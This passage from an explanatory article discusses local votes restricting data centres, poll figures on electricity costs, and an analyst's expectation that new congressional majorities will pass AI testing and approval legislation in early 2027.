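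AI did matter where voters could decide on something directly. More than 30 local measures to restrict data centres, which house the computers for AI, passed on election day. But these votes are weak evidence about trust in AI. In a Politico poll that RealClearPolling describes, 37% of Americans would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre added $5 a month to their electricity bill and to 12% if it added $50. Asked about their biggest concern, 29% named electricity costs and 21% job losses. People see their electricity bills but not the error rate of a benefits system, so local votes may hold the industry to account for its power use long before anyone does so for its reliability.

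Public opinion can influence national law without deciding an election. Hashim argues that the election result made strong AI legislation much more likely, because Democrats had called AI a priority and their large majorities leave them less need to compromise. Members of Congress also have less reason to fear the AI industry's spending, because Leading the Future, a group the industry funds, lost the only competitive race it entered, while groups that campaign for AI safety did well. Hashim expects a bill in the first months of 2027 that would require testing and approval of the most powerful models. Trump would have to sign it, and he has opposed slowing down AI because he fears that China would gain an advantage.
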